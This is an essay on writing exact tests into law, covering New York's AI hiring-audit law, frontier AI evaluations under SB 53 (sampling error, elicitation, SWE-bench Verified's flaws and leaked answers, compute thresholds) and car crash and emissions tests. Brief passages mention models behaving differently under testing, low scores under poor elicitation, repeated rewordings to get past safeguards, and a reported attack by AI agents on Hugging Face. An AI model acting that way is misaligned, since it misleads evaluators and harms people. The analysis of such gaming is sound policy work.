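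Many employers hire a much smaller share of applicants. In comments on the draft rules, the hospital group NYU Langone told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, or about 29 for each post. When so few applicants can succeed, a measure of who reaches the top half is a poor guide to who gets the job.

Filippi and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other measures the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In their own data, neither clearly improved on the median measure. The average stayed above 0.8 in two of the three cases that the median measure had missed, so it missed them too. The other alternative caught all three, but it also flagged white applicants under one model, even though their ratio at the real cut-off was 0.97.

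The researchers accept that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should use it. That would make the audit more accurate, but employers with different cut-offs could no longer share an audit and would lose some of the savings from doing so.

DCWP knew about the problem before it finished the rules. Its official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists a comment of 20 January 2023 from Holistic AI, the audit company where Filippi and colleagues worked. The company warned that scores clustered at two levels could make the measure misleading, but the department kept the median. Holistic AI had a commercial interest in how the city defined audits, though the arithmetic is easy to check.

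### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students searched as a job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

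Some of the other employers had no reason to publish anything, because only 267 of the 391 were advertising jobs in New York at the time. Of those 267, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

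Other searches also found few audits. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* informally checked the city's 20 largest employers and called the number of published audits surprisingly small. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a public tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024.

Nobody outside the companies can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer without one might not use such software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might be violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

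The 23 could easily be right, because the law covers less than its name suggests. The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DCWP's rules narrow this to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way.

An employer that bases 40% of its hiring decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer counts for more than the interview, and the employer can stop auditing unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. The software and its effect on applicants may be almost the same. Many recruiters do not use fixed weights. They form an impression from a score and a CV, and neither they nor an inspector could easily establish which counted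 for more.

New York's law therefore defines the test clearly but leaves unclear when an employer must run it. An employer can calculate its impact ratio to three decimal places and still need a lawyer to tell it whether the law required the calculation. A lawyer who is paid to reduce the client's risk has good reason to suggest changing the weights.

### One violation or seventeen

Applicants have difficulty reporting violations because those who never received a notice probably do not know that software screened their applications. *Null Compliance* describes a system that relies on complaints, and a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports only two complaints in two years.

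The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the December 2025 report, three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems when they reviewed the same companies.

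No court or tribunal has confirmed those 17, and several could belong to one company. Even so, a gap that large counts against the claim that officials can enforce a named test by working through a list. Clear rules did not help much when, as the Comptroller found, DCWP staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The specific rules did make the failure easier to expose, because the Comptroller's staff could compare what companies had published with what the rules required. If the law had asked for "reasonable care" in choosing software, the staff would have had to find out what each company knew and what alternatives it had. DCWP could then have defended many of its decisions as differences of judgment.

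The penalties were also too unlikely to deter employers. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer considering only that penalty would buy one only if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above about 3.7%. With so few complaints and one problem found in 32 reviews, an employer could reasonably have put the chance lower.

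DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, write down its procedures, and interview employers or watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could help most, because an inspector who sees how a recruiter uses a score can judge whether the law applies.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he has described enforcing existing laws as a central part of the city's AI strategy. In City of New York's *Local Law 25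 of 2026* (2026), the council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It is not yet clear whether any of this has led to more penalties under Local Law 144.

### Three causes of a poor result

The law's narrow and uncertain coverage was probably the main reason there were so few audits. The replies from employers support this, although there were only 26, and a company that knew it was breaking the law would probably not have replied. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That counts as a success only if its human recruiters are fairer than the software, and the law does not require anyone to measure this.

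Employers could readily decide that they were exempt because enforcement was weak. Wright and colleagues note that the statute gives DCWP no special power to search for violations, but WilmerHale points out that the commissioner has a general power to issue subpoenas. The department could have asked a random sample of employers what software they used and how much weight they gave it. That would also have shown how many employers the law covers. Without that number, nobody can tell how many of the employers that published no audit were allowed not to.

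Employers stayed silent mainly because of the duty to publish, and less because of the test itself. The statute leaves applicants free to sue, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives them evidence. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which reduces one risk of publishing, but applicants can still sue.

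The published figures look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet some auditors in the related study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Employers may be hiding bad results, choosing favourable data or avoiding audits they expect to go badly. The auditors could also be wrong about the market. A pass mark of 0.8 would have made the law stricter, but without better enforcement it would also have given employers another reason to withhold bad results.

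Requiring a specific test delivered some of the promised savings. Eticas.ai built software that performs the required calculations, and its staff write that it costs much less than a manual audit. They are describing their own product, but the claim is plausible because an employer that has the data needs little more than a spreadsheet to do the calculation. Hiring decisions are also frequent, and Kaplow expected precise rules to be worthwhile for frequent decisions.

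### How far frontier models differ

The coverage problem would be much smaller for frontier models. SB 53 and similar laws identify developers by computing power and revenue, which do not depend on how much weight a company gives an interview. A regulator could list most of the companies involved and ask each one for its results. But a legislature could recreate New York's problem by requiring a test only when a developer "substantially relies" on a model for some purpose, such as automating its own research. The developer would then control both how much it relied on the model and the records of that reliance.

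Biological weapons risk from an AI model would be harder to measure than bias in hiring software. An impact ratio counts real decisions about applicants, and it measures an outcome close to the one the law is meant to prevent. Even so, DCWP chose a version that can miss discrimination among the highest scorers. A biological weapons test has to predict an event that has never happened with the model in question, so a regulator could not check the test against thousands of past outcomes.

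Delays also matter more for frontier AI. New York took almost 20 months to turn a short statute into an enforceable formula, even though it started with a ratio that employers had used for decades. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time, so an agency would have to work much faster, probably with less agreement about what to measure.

Frontier AI developers would be about as reluctant as New York employers to publish bad results, since a worrying score on a biology test could also become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer would have more influence over that score than an employer has over an impact ratio, because the developer controls how the model's capabilities are drawn out during testing.

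## Would a named test measure the risk the law is about?

Unlike New York's bias audit, a test for catastrophic risk has to predict the harm from something easier to measure. Suppose legislators worry about biological weapons and name test T, a set of questions about laboratory work. A regulator who treats a model's score on T as a measure of risk makes three inferences: that the score reflects what the model can do, that its abilities predict how it will behave once people use it, and that its behaviour predicts how likely serious harm is. The false-precision objection is that any of these inferences can be wrong even when the score is exact.

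### Two models with the same score

The last two inferences can change the answer by a factor of 100. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon with a model's help, and full help would raise each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the company's filters keep 99 of them from getting that help, the model adds 0.0009 successful attacks a year, or about one every 1,100 years. If anyone can download the model and remove the filters, it adds 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years.

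These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if evaluators switch off the safeguards before testing, the two models could get the same score on T even though one is a hundred times more dangerous. The risk also depends on how many people want to make a weapon and whether they can get the materials, and no test of the model can reveal either.

A legislature could reply that the score doesn't have to measure the final risk if it is only used to decide which models need strong safeguards, as most developers' own thresholds are. That is an easier standard for T to meet, but the score still has to reflect what the model can do, and somebody still has to judge the safeguards.

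### Forty-six out of a hundred

Suppose the law bans the release of any model that scores 50% or more on T, and a model passes by answering 46 of the 100 questions correctly. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, as it was for the model that scored 58% in the earlier example. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 36% to 56%, so the test has not established that the model's true success rate is below 50%.

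By the same arithmetic, a model that should fail because its true success rate is 55% would score below 50%, and so pass, about 13% of the time. If the developer could run the test three times with fresh questions and report the lowest score, the chance of passing would rise to about 35%. A statute that names T therefore also has to limit retakes, including those by slightly altered versions of the same model.

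The legislature can deal with sampling error by deciding who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below the limit, the whole interval must be below 50%, which on a 100-question test means a score of 40% or less. If the regulator must show that the model is above the limit, the model fails only at 60% or more. Models scoring from 41% to 59% would be unlawful under the first rule and lawful under the second. A longer test narrows this range, and with 600 questions a score of 46% would be just low enough to put the whole interval below the limit.

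This calculation treats the questions as independent. If T consisted of ten questions about each of ten laboratory procedures, a model that was wrong about one procedure might get all ten of its questions wrong. The uncertainty would then be wider than calculated. Repeating the same 100 questions ten times would not solve this, because it would measure how consistently the model answers those questions, not how well it would answer the ones left out.

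### Errors outside the interval

Sampling error is the easiest kind of error to handle because a formula can estimate it. The resulting confidence interval would not account for the error introduced if the evaluator had given the model poor tools, the model had seen the questions before, or a fifth of the official answers were wrong.

Elicitation can change a score much more than sampling error does. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten. An evaluator who allows one attempt and another who allows ten would report very different abilities, each with a narrow interval if the test were long enough. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on a well-known coding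 test, says the group significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable, although the test has the same name.

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how the other two errors arise. In each problem, a model must repair a fault in a real open-source program, and hidden software tests check the repair. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained unfair problems. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 original problems, and 500 were kept. Developers then routinely reported scores on the test when they released new models.

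On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another, the tests checked repairs for three faults, although the instructions described only one.

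If all 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A reader would have attributed the remaining 19 points to missing ability, when fewer than three might have been. OpenAI chose problems for the audit that were difficult for o3, so the flaw rate among the other 362 is probably lower, but the flaws it found still put a low ceiling on what the test can measure.

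Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement that it apparently knew from the program's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems. This shows that answers had leaked into training data, but not how much the leak raised the models' scores.

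OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests the industry uses, but Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks, but called that test "not perfect" too.

OpenAI abandoned the coding test SWE-bench Verified after about 18 months. New York City took 17 months to turn its hiring law into final rules. If a legislature had required the coding test in August 2024 and its agency had worked at New York's pace, the final rules would have appeared about a month before OpenAI abandoned the test.

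The same errors would have different consequences in a test for dangerous abilities. A faulty answer key lowers the score, which on T would make a dangerous model look safe. Leaked questions raise the score and would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which would be unfair to the developer but less worrying for the public. Leaks matter more in a test of safeguards, because a model trained on the exact requests might refuse those but answer reworded versions.

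Developers also have no commercial reason to look for these errors in T, because a score that is too low allows them to release the model. They will pay engineers to find such errors in a coding test, where a score that is too low loses them sales.

### When low scores run out

Developers have often used poor results on difficult tests as evidence that a model is not yet dangerous. If a model cannot do a simplified version of a dangerous task despite serious efforts to elicit its best performance, it probably cannot do the full version. This is one of the best uses of a test, but it stops working when models start to do well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how researchers kept building harder tests, and for a time the scores still put an upper limit on what AI could do. By early 2026, models were close to exhausting even the task collection that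 METR uses to measure the length of tasks AI can complete.

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human programmer needs to complete it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 3 hours. Suppose a statute set the limit at 20 hours, but the longest task in the named test took 16. The test could not distinguish a model capable of 20-hour tasks from one capable of 200-hour tasks, because both could complete every task in it. By November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

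Scores are also hard to interpret below the ceiling. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of warming. Moving from 46% to 50% on T might require much more ability than moving from 26% to 30%, or much less. This is a bigger problem for forecasters than for legislators, since a pass mark works as long as higher scores reliably mean greater ability. But it would matter if a law increased fines with every point above the limit, or required extra safeguards whenever a model scored ten points more than its predecessor.

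### From ability to use

Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would not support the second inference. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and whether the two match. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent. The guide finds that people often use good scores on GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning.

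Test T measures whether the model can answer written questions, but the risk is that the model could give a novice serious help with a weapon. The test is a poor measure of that risk because a novice may not know what to ask, may misunderstand a correct answer, or may fail in the laboratory for reasons that no written question covers. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

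*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for general-purpose models than for the hiring tools that New York regulates. A hiring tool has one job, so an evaluator knows what to measure, can limit the test to the kind of data the tool will receive, and can expect another evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the paper calls the link between those abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous". It recommends that the law regulate particular uses and their effects instead of the model.

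That is sensible advice for a model that helps to choose tenants or draft contracts, where an existing regulator can supervise those uses. It helps less with biological weapons. People who want to make these weapons won't report their use to a regulator, so the model's developer may be the only company the law can reach in time to prevent harm.

Evaluators can rely on fewer inferences if they run the kind of novice study described earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests having the novices simulate the main steps of an attack. This is much closer to what the law is about, but studies with people are expensive, so they tend to have fewer participants and more sampling error. If 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the improvement is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 8 points to an improvement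 of about 48. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from an improvement of about 11 points to one of about 29.

A legislature may therefore have to choose between a question set and a small study. The question set would make a much neater law and give a fairly precise result, but it wouldn't measure the risk the law is about. The small study would measure something close to that risk, but only imprecisely.

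### Crash tests and a talking toy

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no benchmark, even one with sound questions and a large sample, can certify that an AI system is safe in the way a crash test certifies a car. It argues that regulators who expect such a benchmark are making the wrong comparison.

Crash tests work because a causal theory lets inspectors predict what will happen in situations they haven't tested. If a car protects its passengers at 50 km/h, an inspector can expect it to protect them at 30 km/h too, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less force. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about how features such as body weight affect a dose. Deep learning, the technique behind all the leading models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits its data, and nobody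 can say in general which features of a request the model responds to.

Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator writes a test with three dangerous requests, such as one for help building a bomb, and three safe ones, such as one for a cake recipe. By accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and none of the safe ones does. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" gets full marks, but it would still answer a child who asked for bomb-making instructions without using the word. The researchers conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

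The example is a good warning about tests invented at a desk, but its conclusion is too strong. Drug regulators have approved medicines whose mechanism nobody understood, because a trial on suitable patients can show how often a drug works without showing why. The toy's regulator could similarly collect 3,000 dangerous requests at random from real conversations with children and count how many the toy answered. The "help" rule would fail almost immediately. If the toy refused all 3,000, the regulator could be 95% confident that the toy would answer fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar requests, without any theory of how it works.

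In reply to a version of this objection, Stanovsky and colleagues say that developers who keep changing a model until it passes a test will end up fitting it to accidental features of that test, and that this has happened even when the questions were hidden. Using new questions for each attempt would reduce the problem, but someone would have to keep writing or collecting them.

Their argument is stronger for catastrophic risks than for toys. If the toy received a million dangerous requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Attackers don't choose their requests at random. Somebody who tried 1,000 wordings, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Random sampling shows how a model responds to ordinary users but gives little assurance about people looking for its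 weaknesses.

The argument also applies less when a test finds danger than when it is used to rule danger out. If a model designs a working cyberattack during a test, the evaluator knows it can do so, and needs no theory about how it responds to other inputs. If the model fails, the cause might be poor elicitation or an unlucky choice of task. Law 4 in the earlier biological weapons example, which bans the release of any model scoring above S on T, relies on both high and low scores. It would be easier to justify if it treated a high score as proof of a problem and a low score as a reason to test further.

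Stanovsky and colleagues would replace certification with two rules. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices, a human would have to approve what the system does, however well it scores. Other products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. Neither rule would do much about the weapons risk in SB 53, because the researchers are concerned with systems that malfunction. A model that helps somebody make a weapon may be working as it was trained to, and the human overseeing it could be the attacker.

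### The exact number already in the law

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no T and no S, but they contain one exact technical number, the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Legislators use computing power as a proxy because it is easier to measure than the danger they care about.

Computing power is an attractive proxy for practical reasons. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the reviewers must consider. They should prefer definitions that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A dangerous-capability test fails the first criterion because a company can't run it until the model exists. A company can estimate computing power in advance by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model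 by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion values and 30 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁶. With 34 trillion fragments, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and exceeds the limit, though that much extra text is unlikely to make a harmless model dangerous.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations can miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the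 stage of training that follows the initial reading of text. The models therefore did not fall below the limit merely because Anthropic left that stage out of the count.

These models would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish release reports for them. Anthropic might still count as a frontier developer, because training one model above the limit is enough. A reply to backslashN's post points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have exceeded it. But a company that kept every model below the limit would have no duties under the Act, however capable those models were.

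Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders could therefore have wrongly assumed that the law covered a model. That weakens the third advantage of the proxy, since only the developer has the full records.

Kaplan attributes much of the recent growth in ability to better training methods, so the gap is likely to widen. Suppose those methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in one year would need 10²⁶ the next and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The law would cover the first model but not the third, although both could do the same things.

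California also made the limit harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, later amendments removed that power and left the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the legislature. Lowering the limit would bring the models that Kaplan described back under the law, but it would also revive the objection that the law would cover startups.

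Limits could instead be based on a measure closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better training methods improve loss, so a limit based on it would catch an efficient model that the computing limit misses. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have quite different abilities when released. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

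Computing power is better for deciding which models to examine more closely than for measuring how dangerous they are. This kind of filter can include some harmless models, because the only burden on their developers is a further check, but it is not much use if it misses the most capable ones. SB 53 has had trouble with its other boundaries too. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the Act's threshold for reporting.

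### The case for an imperfect test

Supporters of named tests can accept nearly all of this and still want one in the law, because a test that cannot prove a model safe can still be a sensible minimum. Suppose the law required every frontier developer to run T and also to take reasonable care. A developer that ignored other evidence could not use a low score as an excuse, and one with a high score would have to explain itself. Every developer would also have to test for the risk, which some might not do under a vague duty.

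A common test also makes it easier to compare companies. Suppose one developer's model scores 46% on T and another's scores 70%. Even if T has only 100 questions, a gap of 24 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some errors that spoil a single score, such as a faulty answer key, matter less in a comparison because they affect both models. Poor elicitation and leaked questions can still affect one model more than the other, so the comparison is most reliable if the same independent evaluator tests both. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Results from one shared test would be more useful for that purpose than ten companies' descriptions of ten different tests.

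The law can also require reports to give the score and its uncertainty together. A report would be exact without being falsely precise if it gave the result as 46%, with an interval from 36% to 56%, and stated the number of attempts, the tools used and the known faults in the questions. The legislature could require more testing, instead of an automatic pass or fail, for any model whose interval includes the limit.

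The best reply to the objection is that open-ended duties depend on the same measurements. A developer that promises in its framework to hold back dangerous models has to decide which ones are dangerous, and will probably use question sets, agent tasks and studies with the weaknesses described here. OpenAI acknowledged that tracking coding ability, which SWE-bench Verified was supposed to measure, is an important part of its safety framework. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care would hear about the same 46%, perhaps years later and from experts paid by the parties. If a company publishes only its conclusion that the risk is low, outsiders cannot calculate an interval or check the answer key for errors.

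One advantage of open-ended duties is that developers who choose different tests are less likely to all miss the same danger. Suppose any single test has a 30% chance of missing a new kind of risk. If every developer relies on one named test, the chance that nobody notices the risk is 30%, but if five developers with similar models use five independent tests, it falls to about 0.2%. The benefit would be much smaller in practice because real tests share methods and designers, and it depends on the developer that finds the danger telling the others. A law that names a minimum test and leaves developers responsible for looking further could keep some of that variety, provided they still had a reason to pay for the extra work.

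## What have cars shown about writing a test into law?

Lawmakers have written car tests into law since the 1960s, long enough for researchers to compare the results with what happened on the road. By official estimates, American vehicle safety rules, which include crash tests, have prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths. In Europe, an equally exact emissions test became steadily less informative as manufacturers learned to do well on it.

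### The crash-test dummy's neck

Since 1966, US law has required every federal vehicle safety standard (a binding rule) to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and, in the words of the U.S. Code, to "be stated in objective terms". Manufacturers have to make sure their own cars comply and face large penalties if the government's tests later show otherwise, so they need to be able to run the same test and get the same result.

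Five petitioners, including Chrysler and Ford, relied on this requirement in the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals case about airbags. At the time only 20% to 30% of people wore lap belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, wanted new cars to protect people who did nothing to protect themselves, which in practice meant airbags. Its rule, Standard 208, would have applied to every seat from August 1975. In the main test, a car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, and the readings from instruments inside its dummies had to stay below specified injury limits.

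The judges sided with NHTSA on most points. They held that it could require technology that manufacturers had not finished developing, and that the evidence supported its choice of airbags over belts. But they rejected the test dummy, whose specification NHTSA had borrowed from an engineering society. The society's committee had warned that the specification described a research tool and should serve only as a guide. Dummies that met it could have stiff or flexible necks, and their chests and heads could vary too. If the limit on a head-injury index were 1,000, a manufacturer might record 900 with its dummy and NHTSA might record 1,100 with another, even though the cars were identical and both dummies met the specification.

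The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions and depend on instruments rather than opinions. NHTSA had promised not to penalise a manufacturer if differences between dummies explained the conflicting results. The judges called this "illusory", because NHTSA itself would have decided whether the dummies had caused the conflict. As in *LabMD*, the company could not have known beforehand what would count as compliance. The court told NHTSA to write a better specification and to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time afterwards. It also sent back the question of soft-top convertibles, which could not pass the rollover test however carefully a manufacturer designed them.

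The judges did not decide whether the dummy predicted injuries to real people. If NHTSA had specified every detail of the dummy in a blueprint, two laboratories could have obtained the same reading from a dummy whose chest behaved nothing like a human one. Manufacturers would have had legal certainty, but the test would not have measured danger any better.

Judge William Miller, who dissented in part, thought "objective" should just mean "measurable", and that NHTSA could make manufacturers help to develop the test. He pointed out that the majority's definition would also rule out the rollover test, in which someone looks to see whether any part of the dummy has left the car. He expected the ruling to indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives. But the majority had a good practical reason for its decision, because the loose specification would have let a manufacturer try several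 dummies and keep the one with the lowest readings.

Airbags arrived late, but the dummy explains only a small part of the delay. NHTSA published a much more detailed specification for it in August 1973. An appeals court later wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that the 1972 rule had "foundered both in the courts and in Congress". A new administration cancelled a later version in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. According to the U.S. Code, Congress eventually ordered NHTSA to issue an airbag requirement by September 1993, 18 years after the original deadline.

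### Did the safety rules reduce deaths?

NHTSA estimates that its safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, according to Collision Repair's *Half-Century Study*. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the safety features cost about $1.05 trillion over those years and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. Most of that benefit is the value assigned to longer and healthier lives. The economic savings alone, such as avoided medical bills and lost work, come to $3.7 trillion, more than three times the cost.

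Manufacturers would have fitted some of these features anyway. Simons and colleagues tried to separate the features fitted voluntarily from those fitted because of the rules, and credited the rules with 63% of the net benefit. That split depends on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without the rules. The number of lives saved is also an estimate, because nobody can observe the crash that would have happened in a less safe car. Jensen, a reporter for FairWarning, quotes NHTSA as warning that no database could supply exact counts.

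It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from crash tests. An earlier NHTSA study, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), credited safety technologies with saving 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of these. The law could get belts into cars with a fairly simple installation requirement, but they saved more lives as more people wore them. Features such as airbags, safer steering columns and stronger doors, where performance in a crash matters more, accounted for another 231,745.

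Private tests, as well as federal ones, pushed manufacturers to improve. IIHS, which US insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond the federal minimum. There is strong evidence that the safety rules as a whole reduced deaths, but it does not show how many deaths a vaguer duty to build safe cars would have prevented.

### Twenty-seven grams on paper, nine on the road

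Until 2017, the EU tested new cars with the New European Driving Cycle, in which a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds while the car ran on rollers in a laboratory. The average speed was 34 km/h and the maximum 120 km/h, according to *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*, a British government report. In 2009 the EU adopted binding targets for the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of new cars, with penalties for manufacturers that missed them, which made good laboratory results worth a lot of money.

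The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and car magazines in a yearly series of studies. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, used data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They found that road emissions exceeded official emissions by 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017. They also used records from a German fuel-tracking website to estimate average emissions across the EU:

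| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimated CO₂ on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Between 2009 and 2017, the average CO2 emissions of new cars fell by 27 g/km in official tests but by only 9 g/km on the road. Two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in real driving.

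The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were designing for the test. Changes in how people drove did not explain the gap's growth. Before the laboratory test, manufacturers measured how much air and friction slowed the car so that the rollers could imitate a road. Independent testers found more resistance than manufacturers had reported. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to these values, and another attributed more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. Laboratories also ran the test with the air conditioning off.

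Manufacturers could legally use many of these allowances, and their small effects add up. Five allowances that each lower the result by 3% would reduce a measurement of 140 g/km to about 120. Tietge and colleagues point out that this put manufacturers with more realistic figures at a disadvantage, because their competitors could meet the same target more cheaply.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went further and fitted software that recognised the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that ran their full pollution controls only during testing. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

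Lawful tuning means choosing favourable test conditions, or designing the car to do well in them. A "defeat device", the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, makes the car work differently when it detects a test. Using a fixed laboratory cycle made the test repeatable but also easier to cheat, because software can easily detect that the wheels are turning while the steering wheel stays still and that the speeds follow a published pattern.

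Tuning was not always easy to distinguish from cheating. EU law bans defeat devices except where the car needs them to protect its engine. Some manufacturers used that exception to defend software that reduced pollution controls in cool weather. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the exception could not cover a device that would operate for most of the year. The EU therefore needed a less precise rule alongside its precise test, and courts had to decide what that rule meant.

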